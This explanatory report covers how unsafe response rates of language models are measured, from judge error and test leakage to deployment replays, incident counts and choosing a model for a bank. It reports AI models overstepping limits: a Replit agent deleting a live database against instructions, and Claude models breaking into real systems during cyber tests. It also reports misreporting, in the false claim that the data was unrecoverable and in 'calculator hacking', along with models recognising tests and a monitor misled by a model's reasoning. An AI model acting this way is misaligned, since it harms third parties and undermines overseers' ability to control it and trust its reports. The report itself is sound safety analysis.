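| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 68.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, unsure counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 7.9% | 15.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 22.6% |

All seven judges would greatly overstate a true rate of 0.5%, while five would understate a true rate of 20%. Their errors also depended on the attack. Prompts that asked for an acrostic, in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message, drew some of the highest shares of unsafe replies, but no judge caught more than about 26% of those replies.

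The reference labels are imperfect too. Other models supplied most of them, and experts checked only samples, so an error that all the models shared could have gone uncorrected. The policy was also so strict that a faithful translation of a sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures counted as unsafe, and a judge could reasonably disagree.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels instead, and found that four judges did little better than chance on average. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which were harder cases than usual, so the results can't provide a general miss rate. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so adding more judges does not necessarily correct such errors.

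False alarms can also outnumber real failures in a test of harmless prompts. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), twenty models that accept images gave 1,435 replies to ten such prompts. Automated judges flagged 352 replies as harmful, about 7.8 times as many as people did. The judges wrongly flagged 23.4% of the safe replies, often because of sensitive vocabulary, and missed 42.2% of the harmful ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that such judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice and better at spotting explicit violence.

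Some judges do much better. Alt's judge agreed with a human on 48 of 50 answers, but with such a small sample, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 87% to 99%.

The correction formula needs the share of safe replies that a judge wrongly flags and the share of unsafe replies that it misses, but published error rates may be shares of all replies. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for a judge checked on 270 replies. These appear to be shares of all 270, or 10 false alarms and 26 misses. Based on the other published figures, the judge seems to have wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe replies and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

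### Why rates from different studies don't compare

Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first system's unsafe replies and 16% of its safe ones, but 90% and 30% of the second's. A real model's style can cause such differences. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful. They recommend that testers report a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

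Success rates from two studies are hard to compare because the studies usually also differ in their policies, harmful goals and numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody in medicine would compare two-year survival after one treatment with three-year survival after another. They put Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for their best jailbreak, also counting the best of about 50 attempts per prompt, but had allowed their baseline without a jailbreak only one. Different judges scored the two sets of responses, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

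Changing the prompts within one study can change which model ranks as safer. On Yang and colleagues' original prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an unsafe rate of 3.35% and Kimi-K2.5 had 1.86%. On the altered prompts, Kimi was worse, at 30.05% against DeepSeek's 24.87%. How a model receives and carries out a task can matter even more. In Alt's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose the hazardous action in 2% of cases when asked what an imagined robot should do, and in 80% when it controlled a simulated robot arm.

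### Leaked prompts and recognised tests

Many benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the web, so test prompts can leak into training data. A model may then learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer on others. Conley and Chang cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks that lists such contamination among their technical failings, though it is unclear how much it lowers measured unsafe rates. Yang and colleagues published their prompts along with the replies and labels, so others can check the results, but developers can also train on the published data.

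Suppose a share s of the test prompts has leaked and a model has learned safe answers to them, but it fails at its true rate r on the rest. The measured rate is then (1 − s) × r. If half the prompts have leaked, a true rate of 2% is measured as 1%. A tester can check for this effect by comparing results on public prompts with results on hidden prompts of the same kind. AILuminate, for example, has a set of each.

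The measured rate of unsafe responses is also too low if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. If it detects 90% of the test prompts and never fails on those, the measured rate is a tenth of the rate for users whose prompts it doesn't classify as tests. A larger test doesn't correct for leaks or detection, because it only estimates the wrong rate more precisely.

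Researchers agree that models can often recognise tests, but disagree about how much this changes their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. This correlation alone is weak evidence of a causal effect, because the most obvious tests may also contain the most obviously harmful requests. The paper also describes an experiment that provides better evidence, in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading their reasoning can miss some cases.

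*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statement that it is being tested has little effect on its behaviour. In Alt's results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but Alt saw no systematic influence on outcomes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and acting differently because of it as separate questions. The effect of suspecting a test therefore seems to vary between models and tests, and no single correction factor would fit them all. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

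Testers can make models less likely to detect a test. Models in early versions of Alt's benchmark often identified a likely test when a hazard appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before the hazard.

### The older argument from software reliability

Engineers faced a similar problem with software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures proves about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system runs for a further time t without failing, after a clean test of length t₀, is

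t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore only one half. The same reasoning applies to independent replies. After a million safe replies, the chance that the next million will all be safe is one half, and the chance that the next nine million will all be safe is one in ten.

Other evidence can help, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it usually adds little. By their formula, if a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 86% after five. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. In one command and control system, a 3.7-fold increase in the average time between failures took nearly twelve times as much total testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which makes earlier clean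 results less relevant. Updates to a language model carry the same risk, because further training can change behaviour the developer meant to leave alone.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected time to see one failure is 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

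Part of this argument does not apply to language models, because testers can run them quickly and in parallel. Butler and Finelli noted that the problem is smaller for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If 1,000 copies of a model each take ten seconds per reply, they can produce three million replies in about eight hours. Many uses also require far less reliability than aircraft do. For ordinary questions, 3,000 independent trials with no unsafe replies, as assessed by a careful judge, are enough to support an unsafe response rate below one in 1,000.

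Testing cannot practically confirm much lower rates. An operator with a million queries a day who wants at most one failure a year needs a rate of one in 365 million, and showing that rate would take about 1.1 billion trials without a failure. Generating that many replies may be affordable, but someone must also decide whether each is safe, a problem that Butler and Finelli pointed out for ordinary software. If a judge wrongly flagged only one safe reply in 10,000, people would still have to read about 110,000 false alarms.

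Littlewood and Strigini's argument also requires test inputs that are representative of real use. For ordinary customers, an operator can approximate such inputs by sampling past queries. But attackers choose inputs to make the model fail, and may use a method unknown at the time of the test, so no number of trials without a failure on past queries can establish a low failure rate against them.

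## Failures observed in deployed systems

A developer whose model is already in use has users' conversations, so it doesn't have to guess what people will type. It can estimate the unsafe response rate in production by having a judge label a random sample of the replies. Before releasing its next model, the developer can also replay those conversations with it to forecast its unsafe response rate, then check the forecast after release.

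### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked model behaviour before and after release at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They drew users' messages at random from the old model's traffic, kept each conversation up to that point and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real replies.

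One of the 20 was calculator hacking, in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the graders found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 2,800. At a million replies a day, that would be 352 instances. Each is probably minor, but it gives the user a false account of what the model did. It can also happen without a harmful prompt, so a test made up of harmful prompts could miss it.

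Williams and colleagues sampled conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding product Codex. Someone planning a fraud has more reason than most to choose a Temporary Chat, so the sample may understate deliberate misuse. A company that builds its own product on OpenAI's API also can't assume that the rates apply to its users.

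### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. A few errors were far larger. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 in 100,000, about 21 times too low.

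Williams and colleagues compared the replays with the Challenging Prompts tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards. These tests consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the production rate for a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts, which is little better than chance. Those percentages are probably based on no more than 27 cases, because the comparison covered about nine categories and three releases. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a better score on hard prompts means ordinary users will see fewer failures.

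The replays had less of an advantage over a much cruder forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the two did about equally well overall, and the replays were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories. Many of the rates had barely changed. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replays did better in eight. The replays are therefore worth the extra work mainly when a new model behaves differently, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

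To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have reproduced the model's production rates, so any gap came from the replay, for example from tools that responded differently. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked contributed less to the errors. However, the forecasts covered successive versions of one product, and a bigger change to the product could alter its use more.

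The replays were also harder for models to recognise as tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as a test, compared with nearly 100% of some standard coding tests. Outsiders can get part of this benefit from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI found that the WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in production.

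A forecast can match a later measurement even when both are wrong, because the same graders produced both. If the graders missed half of all failures each time, both rates would be half the true rate. OpenAI also estimates that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that limit would occur 5,000 times daily, so OpenAI still recommends attacks by testers and other targeted checks for rare, severe failures.

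### How a small percentage becomes many people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the figures as percentages of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society converted two of them into numbers of people, using OpenAI's total of 800 million weekly users. The table does the same for the third and adds the results of an update to GPT-5:

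| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Failures on hard test, before and after update | Fall on hard test | Estimated fall in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 73%, 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, 3% | 94% | about 80% |

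The first three columns describe users, not mistakes by the model, and they overlap because one person can show more than one kind of sign. In the other columns, a failure is a reply that does not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines. Such failures could range from not suggesting a helpline to encouraging self-harm.

OpenAI published how much the rate of inadequate replies in production had fallen, but not the rate itself. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning received one important reply, 42,000 of them would get an inadequate one each week in the first case and 4,200 in the second. The hard-test results can't be used to estimate the production rate, because OpenAI chose those conversations for their high chance of failure. The results matched production in showing an improvement in all three areas, but in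 two of them the improvement was larger than in production.

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but acknowledges that small differences in method can greatly change such estimates. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 2,000 would produce about that many flags even if no such messages existed. Clinicians also don't always agree on what counts as a bad reply. When OpenAI had experts rate replies to difficult conversations, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

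Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI made more than 200 violence-related referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for the number. It counts users whom OpenAI considered worth reporting, and it could rise because more users threatened violence, because detection improved or because OpenAI lowered its threshold. Outsiders cannot tell from it how often ChatGPT replied unsafely.

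OpenAI changed its policy at the same time. ChatGPT will now withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when the question looks harmless, and will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. Some replies that were acceptable in October 2026 will therefore count as failures. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, and any rates in it may not be comparable with older ones.

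### When a company's own assistant goes wrong

An organisation's assistant can cause harm or liability without anyone trying to misuse it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, as a page linked in the same reply explained. When the airline refused the refund, Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia.

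In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

Moffatt's question was innocent and the reply broke no rule about violence, fraud or self-harm, so the reply would almost certainly have passed a general safety benchmark. A tester would have needed to compare it with Air Canada's refund policy to detect the error. The case is weak evidence about how often current models make such mistakes, because the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released and Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked.

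In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

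Lemkin's instructions forbade the damage, so a benchmark of harmful requests would not have caught the failure, though a test of agents on ordinary tasks might have. Replit's remedy was to remove the agent's access to the live database, which prevents the agent from deleting it whatever the model's unsafe response rate, and without making the model more obedient.

In October 2026, the promised guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens were not working properly, according to tests by the nonprofit Common Sense Media (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Chakarian (2026) also describes a failure of the product's alerts in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. This evidence comes from testing and does not show that a particular child was harmed.

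A teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts is in danger but isn't attacking the model. A benchmark could check whether the model replied with care and suggested a helpline, and the model might pass. But the benchmark would not detect a failure to alert the parents, because a separate part of the system sends the alert. Only a test of the whole product, with a linked parent account, can detect that failure.

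### Four break-ins during tests

Faults in a system's set-up and in its model can also combine. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, rather than in customer deployments. In each test, Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret text. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but an outside company's misconfigured test environment left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests.

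| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described them as simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Decided that it was on a copy of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised otherwise |
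| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort the task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic initially described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had treated the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

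The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted models partway through incidents and changed what they could see. When Mythos 5 saw stronger signs that the internet was real, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it hardly changed its actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

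Both explanations have merit. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But a more careful model would have stopped when it found signs of a real target. A score for harmful prompts measures neither fault. The prompts asked for hacking, but only of a practice machine, and a refusal would have meant failing the exercise. A model that refused every criminal request could still attack the wrong company while doing an authorised job.

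Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Once Anthropic built one, the failure was easy to reproduce, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Those two models acted harmfully only after concluding, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how often they would attack a real target.

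Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. With the model's reasoning removed from the transcript, the share rose to about 50%. Before relying on one model to monitor another, an operator should test whether including the reasoning makes the monitor less effective.

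Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another break-in, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AI Security Institute test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In a test at OpenAI, models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

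OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring, which now covers most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Some uses remain unmonitored, so a customer would need to ask whether its own is among them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes an approach that combines isolated environments during research with blocking safeguards and monitoring after release.

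A monitor usually looks for known kinds of failure. To find unknown kinds, OpenAI has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then consider whether the model caused it. This method would probably miss harmful replies that please the user, such as good instructions for a scam.

### What incident counts leave out

The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, lists 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI, a rise of 55%. If AI use grew by more than 55% in 2025, recorded incidents per use fell. Nobody has a reliable count of total use across all companies, so these counts can't show whether AI became safer. The database also covers all kinds of AI, not only language models.

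The counting method matters even more than the trend. Human editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database, which makes the records better but slower to appear, and favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both rely on incidents becoming public. Moffatt's case did so through a tribunal claim over a few hundred dollars, but most customers who receive a wrong answer probably never complain, or never find out it was wrong.

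A developer's logs can supply the total number of runs needed to calculate a failure rate, but the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A fourth incident, involving one more run, was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as severe, which gives a rate of seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the larger collection includes many runs in which no such break-in was possible.

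Outsiders see only the part of these logs that developers decide to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. The cases show how real criminals use the models, but they exclude anyone Anthropic failed to detect. Developers sometimes publish unflattering results, as OpenAI did with its 21-fold error and Anthropic did with its revised account of the break-ins. A company that publishes nothing may have fewer failures, or it may not have looked for them.

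## Choosing and testing a model for a particular use

The failures at Air Canada and Replit depended heavily on the setup around the model, so an organisation needs to know how much its choice of model matters.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model can't be judged safe or unsafe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention a project's urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A developer could guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email only by making it refuse to write emails. Similarly, someone running a disinformation campaign can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

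Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email. A company that hosts a model can also review a whole account, which may contain hundreds of queries and so gives much better evidence of intent than any single query.

The argument is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is bad however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for memorised copyrighted text. They think the argument is weaker for bias, accidents and hidden instructions, and they accept that it makes sense to study the model itself for bad legal or medical advice. Many of the failures a business is most likely to face are of these kinds. The phishing example is also less convincing for agents, because an agent that builds both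 the email and the malicious web page has access to both.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't think training models to refuse is useless.

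The choice of model determines how effective the other safeguards have to be. Suppose an operator wants at most 0.1% of harmful prompts to get an unsafe response. If the model gives an unsafe response to 1% of them, a filter has to catch 90% of those responses. If the model does so for 4%, the filter has to catch 97.5%.

### The use, its users and its failures

An organisation should start by writing down what the system is for and who will use it. Take a bank that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about accounts, cards and fees. The assistant can look up a customer's own balance but can't move money. Its users are adult customers, a few of whom will be in distress, and some fraudsters who pose as customers. The bank expects 2 million messages a month.

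The bank then ranks the possible failures by severity. Severe failures might include revealing one customer's details to another, helping a fraudster, and responding badly to someone who mentions suicide. Recommending an investment could be moderate, and writing a customer's school essay minor.

The list should include some failures that involve no bad intent. *SABER* (2026) tests coding agents in software projects, where they can run commands and change files. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 47.7% of harmful runs, following planted instructions for 25.4%, and complying with a harmful operation for 25.1%. The bank's assistant can do less damage than a coding agent, but it could still misread a question and quote the wrong fee. Such errors come from ordinary questions, so the bank should test its assistant's accuracy separately.

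### Weighing failures against refusals

The next step is to estimate what share of messages will be harmful. For the bank, a harmful message is any that invites a reply its policy forbids, even an innocent one such as a request for investment advice. Suppose staff read a random sample of 4,000 messages from a pilot and label 20 of them, or 0.5%, as harmful. At that rate, 10,000 of the 2,000,000 monthly messages would be harmful and 1,990,000 harmless.

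Suppose the bank's tests of two models then give these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to harmful messages | 1% | 4% |
| Refusals of harmless messages | 3% | 0.3% |
| Failures per month | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless messages refused per month | 59,700 | 5,970 |

Model A avoids 300 failures a month but makes 53,730 extra refusals, about 179 for each failure avoided. Model A is therefore better only if an average failure harms the bank more than 179 refusals do.

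The bank can compare failures and refusals by estimating what each costs. If one refused customer in four phones instead, and a call costs $8, a refusal costs $2 on average. Model A is then worth choosing if an average failure costs more than about $358. This estimate ignores customers who give up or leave the bank. Including them would raise the cost of a refusal and therefore the threshold. Writing someone's school essay costs the bank far less than $358, but revealing a customer's details could cost far more.

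As before, h is the harmful share of messages and f a model's unsafe response rate on them. If r is its refusal rate on harmless messages, the break-even number of refusals per failure is

((1 − h) / h) × (r_A − r_B) / (f_B − f_A).

For the bank, the break-even point is 199 × 0.027 / 0.03, or about 179 refusals. This depends heavily on h, the share of messages that are harmful. With only 20 harmful messages in the sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.8%, which puts the break-even point between about 116 and 294 refusals.

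### Why a filter favours the more permissive model

Suppose the bank adds a filter that catches 90% of either model's failures. Model A's failures fall from 100 to 10 a month and B's from 400 to 40. A now has only 30 fewer failures than B, but it still refuses 53,730 more harmless messages. The break-even point rises tenfold, to about 1,791 refusals per failure, or $3,582 at the prices above.

The filter can block most of B's unsafe replies, but it can't turn A's refusals into useful answers. Its false alarms hardly affect the comparison, because they occur with both models. A filter that wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless messages would add just under 1,000 refusals a month to either model's total.

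Model A becomes more attractive as the share of harmful messages rises:

| Share of messages that are harmful | Break-even without filter | Break-even with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,799 refusals | 17,991 refusals |
| 0.5% | 179 refusals | 1,791 refusals |
| 5% | 17 refusals | 171 refusals |

An assistant for the bank's own staff might belong in the first row, and a public chatbot that attracts pranksters might belong in the last. The same bank could reasonably choose B for one and A for the other.

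The calculation assumes that the filter catches the same share of both models' failures. Model A may have learned to refuse the blatant requests that a filter also catches easily, so its remaining failures may mostly involve disguised requests. If the filter caught 95% of B's failures but only 70% of A's, B would have 20 failures a month and A would have 30, so B would be better on both counts. The opposite is also possible, so the bank has to measure the filter's performance with each model.

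### Which published scores apply

Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, published a framework in 2025 that rules out models that fail an organisation's non-negotiable requirements, such as rules on security and data, before comparing the scores of the rest. Its example is DeepSeek's own online service, whose terms at the time let the company train on customers' data. That made the service unsuitable for many businesses, however well the model performed.

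The bank can then discard benchmark categories that have little to do with its assistant. A useful checklist is the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, which Artificial Analysis published alongside its Safety Index. The taxonomy has five areas, but the index covers only parts of two of them:

| Area | Risks in the score | Examples of risks left out so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive hacking | Malicious tool calls, extraction of safety policies |
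| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal data or training data, model theft |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | Sexual imagery made without consent |
| Human-AI interaction | None | Deception, dark patterns, sycophancy |
| Bias | None | Profiling, marginalisation |

The score covers self-harm, which clearly matters to the bank because customers in debt may mention it. It also covers weapons and hacking, which matter much less. Disclosing personal data would be among the bank's worst failures, but the score doesn't cover it. Artificial Analysis plans to add the missing areas in later versions. Until then, a high index score is little evidence of how a model would handle most of what could go wrong at the bank. The bank should still check that its assistant refuses requests about weapons, since customers can type anything,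 but small differences between models there shouldn't decide its choice.

Credo AI weights each benchmark by its relevance to the intended use instead of discarding categories. This is sensible in principle, but the weights may not differ much between uses. For example, Credo AI rates MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure, as highly relevant to customer service, tutoring, property valuation and military intelligence, so including it does little to tailor a score to any one of them. Credo AI calls tests of an organisation's own use the gold standard, but says that most organisations lack the expertise to run them.

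### Staying within a narrow role

General safety scores also give little idea of whether a model will keep to its assigned role. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to give each model 21 roles, such as a bank's helper or a medical scheduler, with lists of what it should and shouldn't do. They asked each model questions within the role, then unrelated factual questions that it should refuse. They also had another model disguise the unrelated questions as part of the role.

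| Model | In-role questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

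Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest average safety score of the 20 models in Contreras' study, yet here it answered 92% of the plain off-topic questions. It is good at refusing harmful requests, but it usually answers harmless ones outside its role, which a general safety benchmark treats as correct.

The model's role also affected how often it refused. As an assistant for a human resources department, Llama 3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions, compared with an average of 4% over all 21 roles. But once it had answered one such question, it refused only 3% of later ones in the same conversation. A bank that tested only single questions could miss this drop.

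A bank's model does the bank little harm just by answering a biology question. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that ignores obvious limits can't be trusted with subtle ones. That is plausible but unproven, because a model could treat an off-topic question as trivial and still protect customers' data. The bank should class such answers as minor failures and test directly for serious ones.

### Following the organisation's own rules

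Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such rules more directly in *Compass*. They invented organisations in eight industries, listed what each one's chatbot may and may not do, and generated 5,920 questions from the lists. A carmaker's chatbot, for example, may quote crash-test ratings but not mention other manufacturers. The seven models in the main comparison gave suitable answers to 97.5–99.8% of plain permitted questions, but responded correctly to only 13.0–39.6% of plain forbidden ones and 3.3–20.5% of disguised forbidden ones.

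These results probably make the chatbots look worse than they are, because a response to a forbidden question counted as correct only if the chatbot refused outright. A chatbot that gave the permitted part of an answer and left out the forbidden part would have failed, although many organisations would want that kind of answer.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Beyond Single-Policy* by stating in advance what each reply must include and what it must leave out. They invented 30 companies with 882 rules between them. The five models tested this way made errors in 2.42% to 4.15% of cases when a question involved only one rule, and in 15.89% to 49.33% when it involved several. The difference from Choi and colleagues' results must come partly from the scoring, but the single-rule questions also covered things a chatbot may or must do, and the models were newer.

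The increase does not seem to come from longer questions. The error rate was 29.25% for the shortest quarter of the multi-rule questions and 30.65% for the longest quarter. For most models, the hardest cases were those where the chatbot had to ask for something before answering, such as proof of identity, which is routine in banking.

Questions that involve more than one rule are common in real use. They made up 47.6% of 1,000 human-labelled cases from deployed chatbots and were about three times as likely as the other cases to go wrong. At those rates, they would account for nearly three quarters of all errors. Liu and colleagues also put 90 multi-rule questions to three cities' public chatbots, which got 44 of them wrong. They chose difficult questions, so the result doesn't estimate how often residents get bad answers.

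The bank can copy this method. A customer might report a stolen card and ask, in the same message, which fund to sell to pay the rent. The test should require a reply that explains how to block the card and doesn't recommend a sale. A judge that checked only for forbidden content would pass a blanket refusal, even though that refusal could leave the card active.

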